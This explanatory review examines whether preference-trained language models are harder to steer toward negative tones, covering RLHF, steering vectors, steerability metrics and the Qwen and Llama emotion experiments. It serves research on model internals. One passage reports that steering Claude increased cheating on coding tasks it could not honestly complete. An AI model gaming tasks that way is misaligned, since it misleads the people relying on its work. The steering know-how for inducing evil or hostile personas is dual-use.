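# Are preference-trained language models harder to steer toward negative tones than positive ones?

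## Valence, preference training and steering

Developers train most chat models on judgements about which of two answers people prefer, and the resulting models tend to sound helpful and upbeat by default. A user can ask for a different tone, and a researcher with access to a model's internals can steer the model toward one directly by altering the numbers it computes as it writes.

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both prompting and steering with anger on two small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They first gave the models the standing instruction "Always reply in anger", followed by short messages about everyday events, such as a user's report that a team brainstorm had led to a successful product launch. Then they removed the instruction and instead added a list of numbers that they had computed to represent anger to the model's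 internal activations. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction produced an angry reply 95.8% of the time and the added numbers did so 0.6% of the time. With Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figures were 100% and 93.3%.

The first question is whether preference-trained models are harder to steer toward sad, angry, pessimistic or hostile output than toward pleasant output, either by prompting them or by changing their internals. The second is whether preference training is the cause in any models where this is true.

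### What counts as a negative tone

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion, tone or outcome is. Joy has positive valence and fear has negative valence. Psychologists usually pair it with a second dimension, arousal, which runs from sleepy to alert. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant, for example, but excitement has higher arousal. Happiness and sadness are at opposite ends of valence, and both have moderate arousal.

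The older vocabulary is easy to misread. LaRowe, Connell Bohlen and Williams (2024) point out in *There is no happiness in positive affect* that one standard model in psychology reserves "positive affect" for states that are both pleasant and highly activated, which includes excitement but not plain happiness. They sampled 140 research articles on affect and found that over half of those relying on this model showed signs of misreading it. Experiments on language models can also confuse valence with arousal. Comparing "happy" with "angry" changes both, so either could cause a difference in the results.

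Researchers have found both dimensions in at least one language model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for the axes along which these vectors differ most. Positions on the first axis correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and those on the second with human ratings of arousal at 0.66. The researchers did not find this surprising, since much simpler models of word meaning would probably show a similar layout, and they drew no conclusion about whether the model feels anything.

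Negative valence is different from harm, since a sad poem can be harmless and a cheerful letter can talk a pensioner out of her savings. Anger can also accompany the recognition of harm. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that the "angry" vector became active as Claude reasoned about a request to raise engagement among young, lower-income users who spend heavily. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so if a model resists being steered toward cruelty, the cause may be that training rather than the negative tone.

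A negative answer is also distinct from a negative tone. "No, the scan shows no tumour" is good news, and a model can warmly tell a student that a proof fails. The tone of a text can also differ from its subject, as in an angry reply to a successful product launch. To separate tone from subject, Wang and colleagues wrote a good, a neutral and a bad outcome for each everyday scenario and asked for every emotion in response to each outcome.

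### Preference training

A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the unfinished line "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

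The first step from one to the other is instruction tuning. Developers continue the next-word training on examples of questions with good answers, until the model reliably answers what it is asked. Preference training comes next. People, or another model standing in for them, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, then learns to predict these choices. The usual assumption is that only the difference in scores counts:

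$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the score. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point difference raises that to 88%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and unlimited pursuit of it tends to go wrong. Developers therefore aim for high reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

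$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The model in training is $\pi$ and the starting model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their probabilities for answers differ, and $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence.

This penalty is much smaller for removing a rare tone than for making it universal. Suppose one in twenty of the starting model's answers to a prompt is gloomy. Removing the gloomy answers, and leaving the rest in their old proportions, incurs a penalty of only about $0.05\beta$. Making every answer gloomy incurs a penalty of about $3\beta$. Even a slightly lower score from the reward model can therefore lead training to remove a rare tone.

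Tone enters preference training through the comparisons, since the objective itself has no term for it. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation. One answer tells them to stop overthinking it, and another calls the panic a normal reaction. If raters keep choosing the second kind, training rewards warmth and it becomes more common.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Because the objective above has a closed-form solution, DPO can train directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. Only the gap between them has to grow, so both probabilities can fall. Lambert notes that this often happens, with the rejected answer falling further, and that some of the lost probability may go to kinds of text that neither answer represents.

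The instruct model that developers release has usually been through all of this, and recent recipes also add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A difference between a base model and its instruct version is therefore weak evidence about the effect of preference training. The preference data also may not reflect what people prefer. According to Lambert, the chosen answers for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected ones came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Wherever the two models differed in tone, the larger model's tone was therefore treated as preferred.

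### Steering with prompts and with vectors

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. The simplest form is a prompt such as "Always reply in anger". The other form changes the model's activations directly.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each. Every layer computes an update from these numbers and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are called activations. Because the layers work by addition, an experimenter can also add numbers to the residual stream.

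The usual choice is a difference of means. Researchers collect texts that show a trait and texts that do not, record the activations for both at some layer, average each set and subtract. The result is a steering vector $v$, which they add to the activations $h$ during generation, scaled by a number $\alpha$:

$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

In a simplified model with two activations per token instead of thousands, if angry texts average (1, 4) and calm texts average (3, 1), the anger vector is the difference, (−2, 3). Steering with this vector moves a token's activations from (3, 2) to (2, 3.5) when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and to (1, 5) when $\alpha$ is 1.

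Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that adding the mean difference to the negative examples brings them closer to their positive partners, in squared error, than adding any other single vector. In their multiple-choice tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the mean difference also beat vectors from two other families of methods. However, the theorem is about activations and doesn't establish what the model will write.

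Persona vectors apply the recipe to character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates it. Given the name of a trait, such as "evil", and a description, the pipeline generates prompts that draw out opposite behaviours. The vector is the difference in activations between answers that show the trait and answers that do not. Later work often adds a filter. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers kept a pair only if the positive answer scored at least 50 and the negative one scored below 50. Such a filter is a problem for negative traits when a model seldom gives evil answers on request, because few pairs are left to average.

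Base models need a different procedure because they have not been trained to follow system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the prompting for them but notes that the method still requires a model fluent enough to write the example texts.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) explains that a larger $\alpha$ generally brings out more of the trait until the text becomes incoherent, so researchers pick a value that balances the two. The same $\alpha$ can also mean different things in different studies. Wang and colleagues set it to 8, then multiplied it by a unit vector and by the root-mean-square size of the activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3,072 numbers per token, the resulting vector is about a seventh as long as the activations. They added it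 at ten layers, and only at the last token of the user's message. In an experiment on Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues added a vector half as long as the typical activation, across a band of middle layers and on every token that described the option. A model that hardly responds to one of these treatments could still respond to the other.

### What a minus sign does

A negative $\alpha$ moves the activations in the opposite direction. In the toy model, an $\alpha$ of −0.5 moves the token at (3, 2) to (4, 0.5), away from the angry average and toward the calm one. Whether a negative $\alpha$ produces the opposite tone depends on what the researchers subtracted when they built the vector.

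Wang and colleagues built a vector for each of six emotions by comparing that emotion with the average of all six. These vectors sum to roughly zero before they are rescaled to length one, so subtracting the anger vector amounts to adding the vectors for happiness, surprise, sadness, fear and disgust. Because three of those five emotions are unpleasant, adding the happiness vector alone steers more directly toward a pleasant tone.

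Anthropic's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 show a similar gap in behaviour between two interventions that might sound equivalent. On coding tasks that the model could not honestly complete, subtracting the "calm" vector increased cheating and filled the text with capitalised outbursts. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but the writing sometimes stayed composed.

Adding a steering vector can even push a model away from the intended concept. Torop and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, in three open-weight models. Some vectors separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well, but suppressed the concept when added. Im and Li found that where their model already favoured the target answer, adding the mean-difference vector lowered that answer's probability by between 7 and 53 percentage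 points, depending on the behaviour. An experimenter comparing pushes toward pleasant and unpleasant tones therefore has to check that each vector shifts the tone in the intended direction.

### How researchers score tone

Some experiments use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to assign a category such as "sad" or "angry". A classifier that does well on examples like its training data may do poorly on other kinds of examples. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker was expressing, using Claude's activations. It was right between 71% and 83% of the time in four of five kinds of held-out dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly had little discernible emotional content.

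Others score the text with a second language model, called a judge. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to answer yes or no on whether a reply matched the target emotion, and told it to attend to "tone/attitude, not content valence". Without an instruction like this, a judge might mark a calm report of bad news as sad. Judges also have biases, and Lambert notes that models such as GPT-4 favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own.

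The third method measures the model's next-word probabilities instead of judging its writing. The experimenter asks a question with lettered answers and records the probability the model gives each letter. This produces a fine-grained score without a judge, but the score can change a lot while the model's free writing hardly changes. In Im and Li's test of willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, the target letter had an average probability of 68.9% under positive steering and 13.9% under negative steering. When the model answered similar questions in its own words, GPT-4's ratings for the two directions differed by 0.22 on a ten-point scale. The comparison is loose because the written test used different vectors and a fixed multiplier of 1, while the lettered test allowed multipliers up to 3.

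## What "harder to steer" can mean

A model that is easier to steer toward a cheerful tone than a gloomy one may already have been cheerful before steering. It may instead change more per unit of steering in the cheerful direction, or it may lose coherence before its text gets very gloomy. These possibilities need separate measurements because a model can have one of these asymmetries without the others.

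### Lean, responsiveness, reach and headroom

Let $p(s)$ be the share of a model's outputs that have a positive tone when an experimenter steers it with strength $s$. A positive $s$ pushes toward a pleasant tone, a negative $s$ pushes toward an unpleasant one, and $s = 0$ means no steering. For simplicity, every output here counts as either positive or negative. The log-odds of a positive output are

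$$\ell(s) = \ln\frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)}$$

The log-odds of a positive output are zero when half the outputs are positive, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An increase of one unit raises the share of positive outputs from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%.

- Baseline lean is $\ell(0)$, the log-odds without steering.
- Responsiveness is the change in log-odds per unit of steering. For a strength $s > 0$, it is $(\ell(s)-\ell(0))/s$ toward positive and $(\ell(0)-\ell(-s))/s$ toward negative.
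- Reach is the largest share of positive outputs, or of negative ones, that any strength can produce while the text stays coherent.
- Headroom is the distance from the baseline to the end of the scale, which is $1-p(0)$ upward and $p(0)$ downward.

Headroom depends only on the baseline, so if the baseline leans toward one tone, the model has less headroom in that direction. Headroom also exists only on a bounded scale, such as probability, which runs from 0% to 100%, and not on the log-odds scale, which has no limits.

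### A model that is positive 90% of the time

Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are positive, a lean of 2.20 in log-odds, and each unit of steering shifts the log-odds by exactly one in either direction. An experimenter steers the model by 2 units each way.

| | Toward positive | Toward negative |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds after a push of 2 | 4.20 | 0.20 |
| Positive outputs after a push of 2 | 98.5% | 54.9% |
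| Change in percentage points | 8.5 | 35.1 |
| Share of the headroom used | 85% | 39% |
| Push needed for 90% of outputs to have the tone | 0 | 4.39 |
| Responsiveness | 1 | 1 |

The model is equally responsive in both directions, but whether negative steering looks harder depends on the measure. In percentage points, it looks about four times as easy as positive steering. As a share of headroom, it looks harder. It also looks harder if the goal is a model that is negative 90% of the time, because that takes a push of 4.39, while the model is already positive 90% of the time with no push.

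The right measure depends on the question. Someone who wants a reliably bleak narrator needs to know how large a push that takes. Responsiveness is more informative about whether training made a model resist negative steering, because the other measures also depend on the model's starting point.

But responsiveness is hard to measure near the end of the scale. With 100 outputs at each setting, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.8 when 98.5% of outputs are positive and 0.2 when 54.9% are. An experimenter therefore needs many more outputs to measure the upward push as precisely as the downward one.

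Real models can come close to this constant shift in log-odds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements typical of five personas, such as a psychopath and someone who believes life has no meaning. They modelled the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona as the sum of a starting value, an amount proportional to the steering strength, and a contribution from examples in the prompt. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with Llama's actual probabilities at 0.98.

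The pattern held only over a limited range of strengths, which was half as wide for the two nihilistic personas as for the three "dark triad" ones. The formula also uses a single slope for adding and subtracting the vector, so it assumes the model responds equally to both. A good overall fit doesn't rule out a moderate difference between the two.

### Lopsided in one measure, even in another

Three invented models show how the quantities come apart. In each pair of figures, the positive direction comes first.

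| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive outputs without steering | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Headroom, in percentage points | 10 / 90 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Responsiveness | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 |
| Largest push that leaves the text coherent | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 4 / 1 |
| Reach | over 99.9% / over 99.9% | over 99.9% / over 99.9% | 98.2% / 73.1% |

In model A, from the worked example, the two directions differ only because the model's starting point isn't neutral. Model B starts out neutral but needs twice as large a push to become negative as to become positive. Model C responds equally to small pushes in both directions, but its text becomes incoherent at a smaller push in the negative direction than in the positive one. A test with a single push of 1 would show no difference between the two directions in model C.

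Reach depends on how much loss of coherence the experimenter accepts. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that as steering strength grows without limit, a transformer's next-word probabilities stop depending on the prompt and approach fixed values that depend only on the steering vector. They suggest finding the largest strength before the text visibly degenerates, then choosing the strength below it that most brings out the concept while keeping lost quality within a set limit. A fair comparison of reach would apply the same limit to negative and positive steering.

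Another way to measure difficulty is to count how many combinations of settings work. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measured the share of settings that switched a model's language without producing degenerate text. For one nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share was 82.5% when steering from Chinese toward English and 6.6% when steering away from English. The experiment did not test tone, but it shows that the usable range can be much larger in one direction than the other, even when both directions work at some setting.

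How far a model can be steered also depends as much on the method as on the model. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a model can produce from what a user can get it to produce. They sampled outputs from language and image models and asked people to reproduce them by prompting, which people did poorly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows the same kind of gap. It replied angrily when Wang and colleagues asked it to, but almost never when they added their anger vector.

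### The IBM benchmark for prompts

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024), Miehling, Desmond and colleagues at IBM built what they believed to be the first benchmark of how far prompts can steer a model. The paper, published at a computational linguistics conference in April 2025, covers six small chat models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft, all now more than two years old.

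The benchmark defines steerability as how far prompting can move the distribution of a model's behaviour away from its baseline. For each of 32 traits, such as agreeableness or psychopathy, the researchers had statements that fit the trait and statements that contradict it. They put one or more of these into the system prompt as principles to follow. Then they asked the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". From the answers they got a distribution for the probability that the model shows the trait, which they called the model's profile.

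Their index compares three profiles: the baseline $p$, the profile $p_k^{+}$ after $k$ steering statements, and the extreme profile $\hat p^{+}$ of a model that gives the trait-consistent answer every time. The Wasserstein distance $W$ measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. For steering toward the trait, the index is

$$\gamma_k^{+} = \frac{W(p,\hat p^{+}) - W(p_k^{+},\hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+},\hat p^{-})}$$

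The first term is the distance available in that direction, or headroom, which the researchers call steering capacity. The second is the distance left after steering. The index for the opposite direction has the same form, with $\hat p^{-}$ as the extreme.

The index divides by the full width of the scale rather than the headroom, so it is close to the plain change in probability. The 90%-positive model would score about 0.09 toward positive and 0.35 toward negative, even though it is equally responsive in both directions.

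More statements generally moved the models further. The more advanced models moved further overall and levelled off after fewer statements. Past a certain point, adding statements sometimes reduced the effect, most clearly for Microsoft's Phi-3-medium. The researchers suggest that defences against jailbreaks that pack many examples into a prompt might explain some of this.

Miehling and colleagues report that models can start with a skewed baseline and also be easier to steer in one direction than the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 0.27 on psychopathy and 0.98 on agreeableness, which left steering little room to raise agreeableness. Averaged over four groups of traits, a single statement moved this model by 0.22 toward a trait and 0.56 away from it. The figures were 0.12 and 0.15 for IBM's Granite 13B, and 0.10 and 0.31 for Phi-3-mini.

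In the benchmark, "negative" means away from the named trait, so negative steering on psychopathy makes a model less psychopathic. The gap is therefore not evidence that negative tones are easier to steer toward. Headroom must also account for part of the gap, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average baseline across the 32 traits was about 0.75, which left three times as much room to move down as up. Headroom is probably not the only factor, because Granite 13B had a similar average baseline of 0.72 and moved almost equally in both directions. But a stronger push near a ceiling also widens the gap, so the averages can't show whether responsiveness differed.

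Later work measured steerability separately from baseline preference. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options with no cue, with a cue toward one option, and with a matching cue toward the other. They define steerability toward an option as how much the cue toward it shifts its log-odds, and asymmetry as the difference between the two shifts. In two of their three benchmarks, about 40% of the conditions with no detectable baseline preference still showed an asymmetry, and the strength of the baseline preference explained at most 17% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. At least for these choices, a model's baseline preference is therefore a poor guide to its steerability.

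Log-odds are undefined when every answer falls in the same category, so Blandfort and colleagues add 0.5 to each count. With this correction, the log-odds of a negative output are 5.3 when 100 out of 100 outputs are negative and 7.6 when 1,000 out of 1,000 are. Two studies of the same saturated model could therefore report different responsiveness only because one collected more outputs.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) added a way to measure unrequested changes. It had models rewrite texts, then measured separately how far they overshot or undershot the requested change and how much they changed the text along other dimensions. Llama-3.3-70B tended to make a text more formal when asked to make it harder to read. Steering toward sadness could also make a text shorter or more formal, and a score for sadness alone would not show this.

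### False signs of resistance

When negative steering has little effect, the cause can be the experiment rather than the model. The most basic problem is a steering vector that doesn't represent the tone. In a test of willingness to accept correction, Im and Li raised the average probability of the target answer to 85.7% using a difference-of-means vector. With the same model, layer and data, a vector along the direction in which the example pairs differed most from one another reached only 64.3%. In that dataset, the second vector was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated the two behaviours.

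A vector can also point the right way but be too short. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the example pairs have their labels swapped, the difference of means shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ times its proper length, so 20% of swapped labels leave a vector 60% as long, and the same multiplier has less effect. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, swapped labels on purpose and found that this shortened the vector much more than it changed its direction. If sad examples are noisier than happy ones, the model will seem harder to steer toward sadness, but rescaling the vectors to equal length should largely remove the difference.

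A test on an easier task can expose a weak vector. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested whether a vector for whether a gambling result was settled or still only on paper could change a Gemma model's wagers. The wagers hardly changed. The paper then tested the vector on the easier task of labelling such results. The share the model labelled as settled rose from 14.0% to 19.8% with strong positive steering and fell to 12.0% with equally strong negative steering, while accuracy stayed near chance. Since the vector barely affected even the labels, the small change in wagers is weak evidence that betting behaviour resists steering.

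The layer and strength can be wrong for only one of the two tones. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked at one layer or a few and had no clear effect elsewhere. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) took a good-news vector and a negative vector from different layers, each chosen as the best for its purpose. On 50 neutral prompts, the good-news vector steadily raised the pleasantness score. The negative vector had a weak effect in the Qwen models and moved the score strongly in the wrong direction in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. This reversal suggests a faulty vector or setting more than resistance, because resistance would leave the score unchanged. Researchers can check for this by searching the same grid of layers and strengths separately for each tone. Im and Li did this for strength, choosing the best of six values once for adding a vector and once for subtracting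 it.

Steering too strongly can instead break the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models toward joy, depression and evil, and a judge checked whether each concept was present. The concept's probability mostly rose along an S-shaped curve, but at some strengths punctuation marks became the most likely next tokens and the text degenerated. A judge will correctly mark a row of dashes as not sad, and an experimenter may then record a failure to steer.

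This damage can differ by direction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that some vectors slightly improved Gemma-2-2B's score on a general knowledge test, and that reversing their sign erased the gain or turned it into a loss. The damage shows up as a tone score that rises and then falls as the strength grows, while coherence drops. If the text becomes incoherent at a lower strength in one direction, that limits reach in that direction, but it shouldn't count as low responsiveness.

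Judges may also be stricter about one tone. Suppose steering makes 80% of outputs happy in one test and 80% angry in another. If a judge recognises 95% of the happy texts and 70% of the angry ones, and never mislabels a neutral text, it will report 76% and 56%.

Indirect evidence suggests that tone affects language-model judges. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), researchers rewrote answers in different emotional tones and asked language models which of two answers was better. A cheerful tone changed the verdicts least and a fearful one most. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated the test in October 2026 for *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* and found that current judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reacted to tone at least as much as the 2024 judges. However, these judges rated quality rather than tone, and the rewriting may also have made the answers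 less clear. Experimenters can test a tone judge directly by giving it texts of each tone that people have already labelled.

Finally, a model may refuse to write the examples needed to compute the vector, which leaves few to average after filtering. The filter in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also drops any that a judge scores below 50 for coherence. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so an average over 10 is more than six times as noisy as one over 400.

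Without a filter, the refusals end up in the vector. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the supposedly cruel answers are refusals, the difference of means becomes

$$v = (1-\varepsilon)(\mu_{\text{cruel}}-\mu_{\text{plain}}) + \varepsilon(\mu_{\text{refusal}}-\mu_{\text{plain}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation for that kind of answer. Adding this vector pushes the model toward cruelty and toward refusing at the same time. Anderson and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced part of a dataset with examples of a different behaviour, and steering then brought out that behaviour too. The warning signs are a low count of usable examples for one tone and refusals in the steered text. Having another model write the examples avoids the problem, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B to write the examples of each concept for every model they steered. The refusals are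 still evidence that the model resists the prompt, but they don't show that its activations resist steering.

### What a study has to report

A reader can interpret a difference between positive and negative steering only if the study gives at least the following:

- the tone scores without steering and at several strengths in each direction, with the number of outputs behind each score, so that the reader can work out lean, headroom and responsiveness;
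- for steering vectors, the source of the examples, the number kept for each tone, the length of each vector, and the layers and strengths tried in each direction;
- a check that each vector moves something it clearly ought to move;
- the rates of incoherent text and refusals at each strength, separate from the tone score;
- the judge's error rate for each tone.

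## Steering toward named emotions

Researchers can compare pleasant and unpleasant tones directly by using the same method to steer a model toward happiness, anger, fear and sadness in turn. Steering toward the unpleasant emotions failed almost completely in one Qwen model, but in several other models it worked about as well as steering toward the pleasant ones, or better.

### Six emotions in matched situations

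Wang and colleagues tested anger as part of a larger experiment on six emotions. A language model wrote 20 neutral first-person scenarios for each of eight everyday themes, such as work, health and travel. It then wrote a good, a neutral and a bad ending for each of the 160 scenarios, which gave 480 situations. The endings were similar in length and contained no emotion words. In one example, someone hands in a weekly report, and the manager praises it, notes the milestones or asks for a rewrite.

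The models were told to reply to each situation six times, once each in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. For each situation, Wang and colleagues compared the last-token activations for each emotion with the average for all six, then averaged the results over the situations. Because the situations were the same for every emotion, most of what is specific to a situation cancels out.

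The researchers tested the vectors on new situations, without the emotion instruction. They added one vector at a time at layers 11 to 20, with a strength of 8, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply matched the target emotion. The table gives the percentage that did, next to the results from prompting alone.

| Target emotion | Llama-3.2-3B, prompt | Llama-3.2-3B, vector | Qwen2.5-7B, prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, vector |
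|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97.5 | 99.6 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| Surprise | 97.5 | 67.7 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| Anger | 100.0 | 93.3 | 95.8 | 0.6 |
| Sadness | 99.8 | 96.0 | 87.3 | 4.9 |
| Fear | 99.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 0.0 |
| Disgust | 99.4 | 93.8 | 88.3 | 3.7 |

Both are instruct models. In Llama, the vectors for all four unpleasant emotions worked at least 93% of the time, and the surprise vector was the weakest. Preference training therefore doesn't always make a model resist vectors for unpleasant emotions.

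In Qwen, the split follows valence closely. Arousal can't explain it, because sadness has lower arousal than anger and fear, yet steering failed for all three. However, only one of the six emotions, happiness, is clearly pleasant. Wang and colleagues also count surprise as positive, but surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant.

### What could explain Qwen's low scores

When prompted, Qwen can write in all six emotions and the judge recognises them, which rules out two explanations for why some vectors failed. A shortage of examples is also an unlikely cause, because in the situations used to build the vectors, Qwen's replies matched the instructed emotion at least 84% of the time for every emotion. Anger had the highest rate, at 96%, yet its vector almost never worked.

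The settings may still have been poorly chosen for Qwen, since Wang and colleagues report no separate search for the best layers and strength for its vectors. The settings are similar in relative terms across the two models. Both have 28 layers, so layers 11 to 20 are at the same relative depth, and the scaling rule makes each vector about 13% as long as the activations in Qwen and 14% in Llama. But two models can process emotion at different depths, and testing one setting doesn't show whether the fear vector would have worked at another layer or at twice the strength.

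A wider search in the same family of models gave a very different ranking. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time, at eight strengths, and asked them to pick their current emotion from seven labels. The table gives the number of layers, out of 88, at which the target label ranked above all others.

| Target emotion | Lowest strength | Best strength |
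|---|---|---|
| Anger | 20 | 29 |
| Happiness | 3 | 29 |
| Sadness | 0 | 19 |
| Fear | 0 | 7 |
| Disgust | 0 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0 | 6 |

Anger was the easiest emotion to induce at low strength and surprise was the hardest, whereas Wang and colleagues almost never induced anger and induced surprise 92.6% of the time. This doesn't contradict their result, because picking the label "anger" is different from writing angrily. But it does show that Qwen2.5 models aren't generally insensitive to anger vectors, and that the choice of layer matters a great deal.

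Wang and colleagues' tables also contain no baseline scores for replies without steering. Qwen may already sound happy in many of its replies, especially to good news, and some of the 93.3% for happiness could come from that tendency. The surprise score is harder to explain this way, since few ordinary replies sound surprised. The vectors for these two emotions probably did have an effect, but with only one steering strength and no baseline, nobody can calculate how responsive Qwen was to either.

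We also can't tell from a score near zero what Qwen wrote instead. Some replies may have been nonsense, since in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering toward joy kept the text fluent but steering toward anger produced garbled profanity.

### Changing selected neurons and attention heads

Wang and colleagues also tried a more selective method. Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains thousands of simple units called neurons, which process one token at a time. They ranked neurons and heads by how much each contributed to an emotion's direction. For each emotion, they then selected a small set, an average of ten per sublayer, with more from the sublayers that most influenced the final emotion. During generation, they shifted only these neurons and heads, by the amounts that distinguish the target emotion from the average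 of all six.

In Llama, this raised accuracy to 100% for surprise, from 67.7%, and to 99.65% over all six emotions. In Qwen, the researchers doubled the size of the shift and reported the results separately for situations with good, neutral and bad endings. The table gives the percentage of Qwen's replies that matched the target emotion.

| Target emotion | Good ending | Neutral ending | Bad ending | Average |
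|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 86.7 |
| Surprise | 100.0 | 97.5 | 86.9 | 94.8 |
| Anger | 7.5 | 8.1 | 39.4 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 31.9 | 42.5 | 95.6 | 56.7 |
| Fear | 31.9 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 40.6 |
| Disgust | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Disgust rose from 3.7% with the vector to 100%, even in reply to good news. Changes to Qwen's internals can therefore reliably produce at least one unpleasant emotion. The average for the four unpleasant emotions rose from 2% to 54%, so much of the original failure was due to the vector method. Anger still failed more than 80% of the time.

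The situation also influenced the tone in both directions. Steering toward sadness worked in 96% of the bad situations and 32% of the good ones, while steering toward happiness worked in 60% of the bad situations and all the good ones. Testing only good situations would therefore make Qwen look much more resistant to sadness than testing only bad ones. A fairer comparison tests each emotion in situations that work against it. In those situations, the success rate was 60% for happiness, 32% each for sadness and fear, 7.5% for anger and 100% for disgust.

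Qwen's activations can also move toward an emotion that rarely appears in its text. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues strengthened up to 512 neurons in each layer and measured how far the activations moved along the direction for the target emotion. They moved 269 for anger, 272 for sadness, 226 for fear and 255 for happiness, compared with 8 for randomly chosen neurons. Each emotion has its own direction, so small differences between these figures mean little. Still, the activations moved about as far toward anger as toward happiness, even though anger rarely appeared in Qwen's text when Wang and colleagues steered with selected components.

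### Safety training as an explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen has "strong inherent resistance to negative emotion steering" and that safety training is the likely reason. They did not test a base model, so their experiment can't separate the effect of training from other properties of Qwen.

Safety training could be the cause only if it blocked the vectors without blocking the prompts. This is possible, because training could teach a model to sound angry only when asked, and the vector test contains no such request. But the explanation would also have to account for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta trained for safety too, and for why steering toward disgust worked when the researchers changed selected components. It is also unclear why safety training would target sadness, since a sad reply to news of a rejected report harms nobody.

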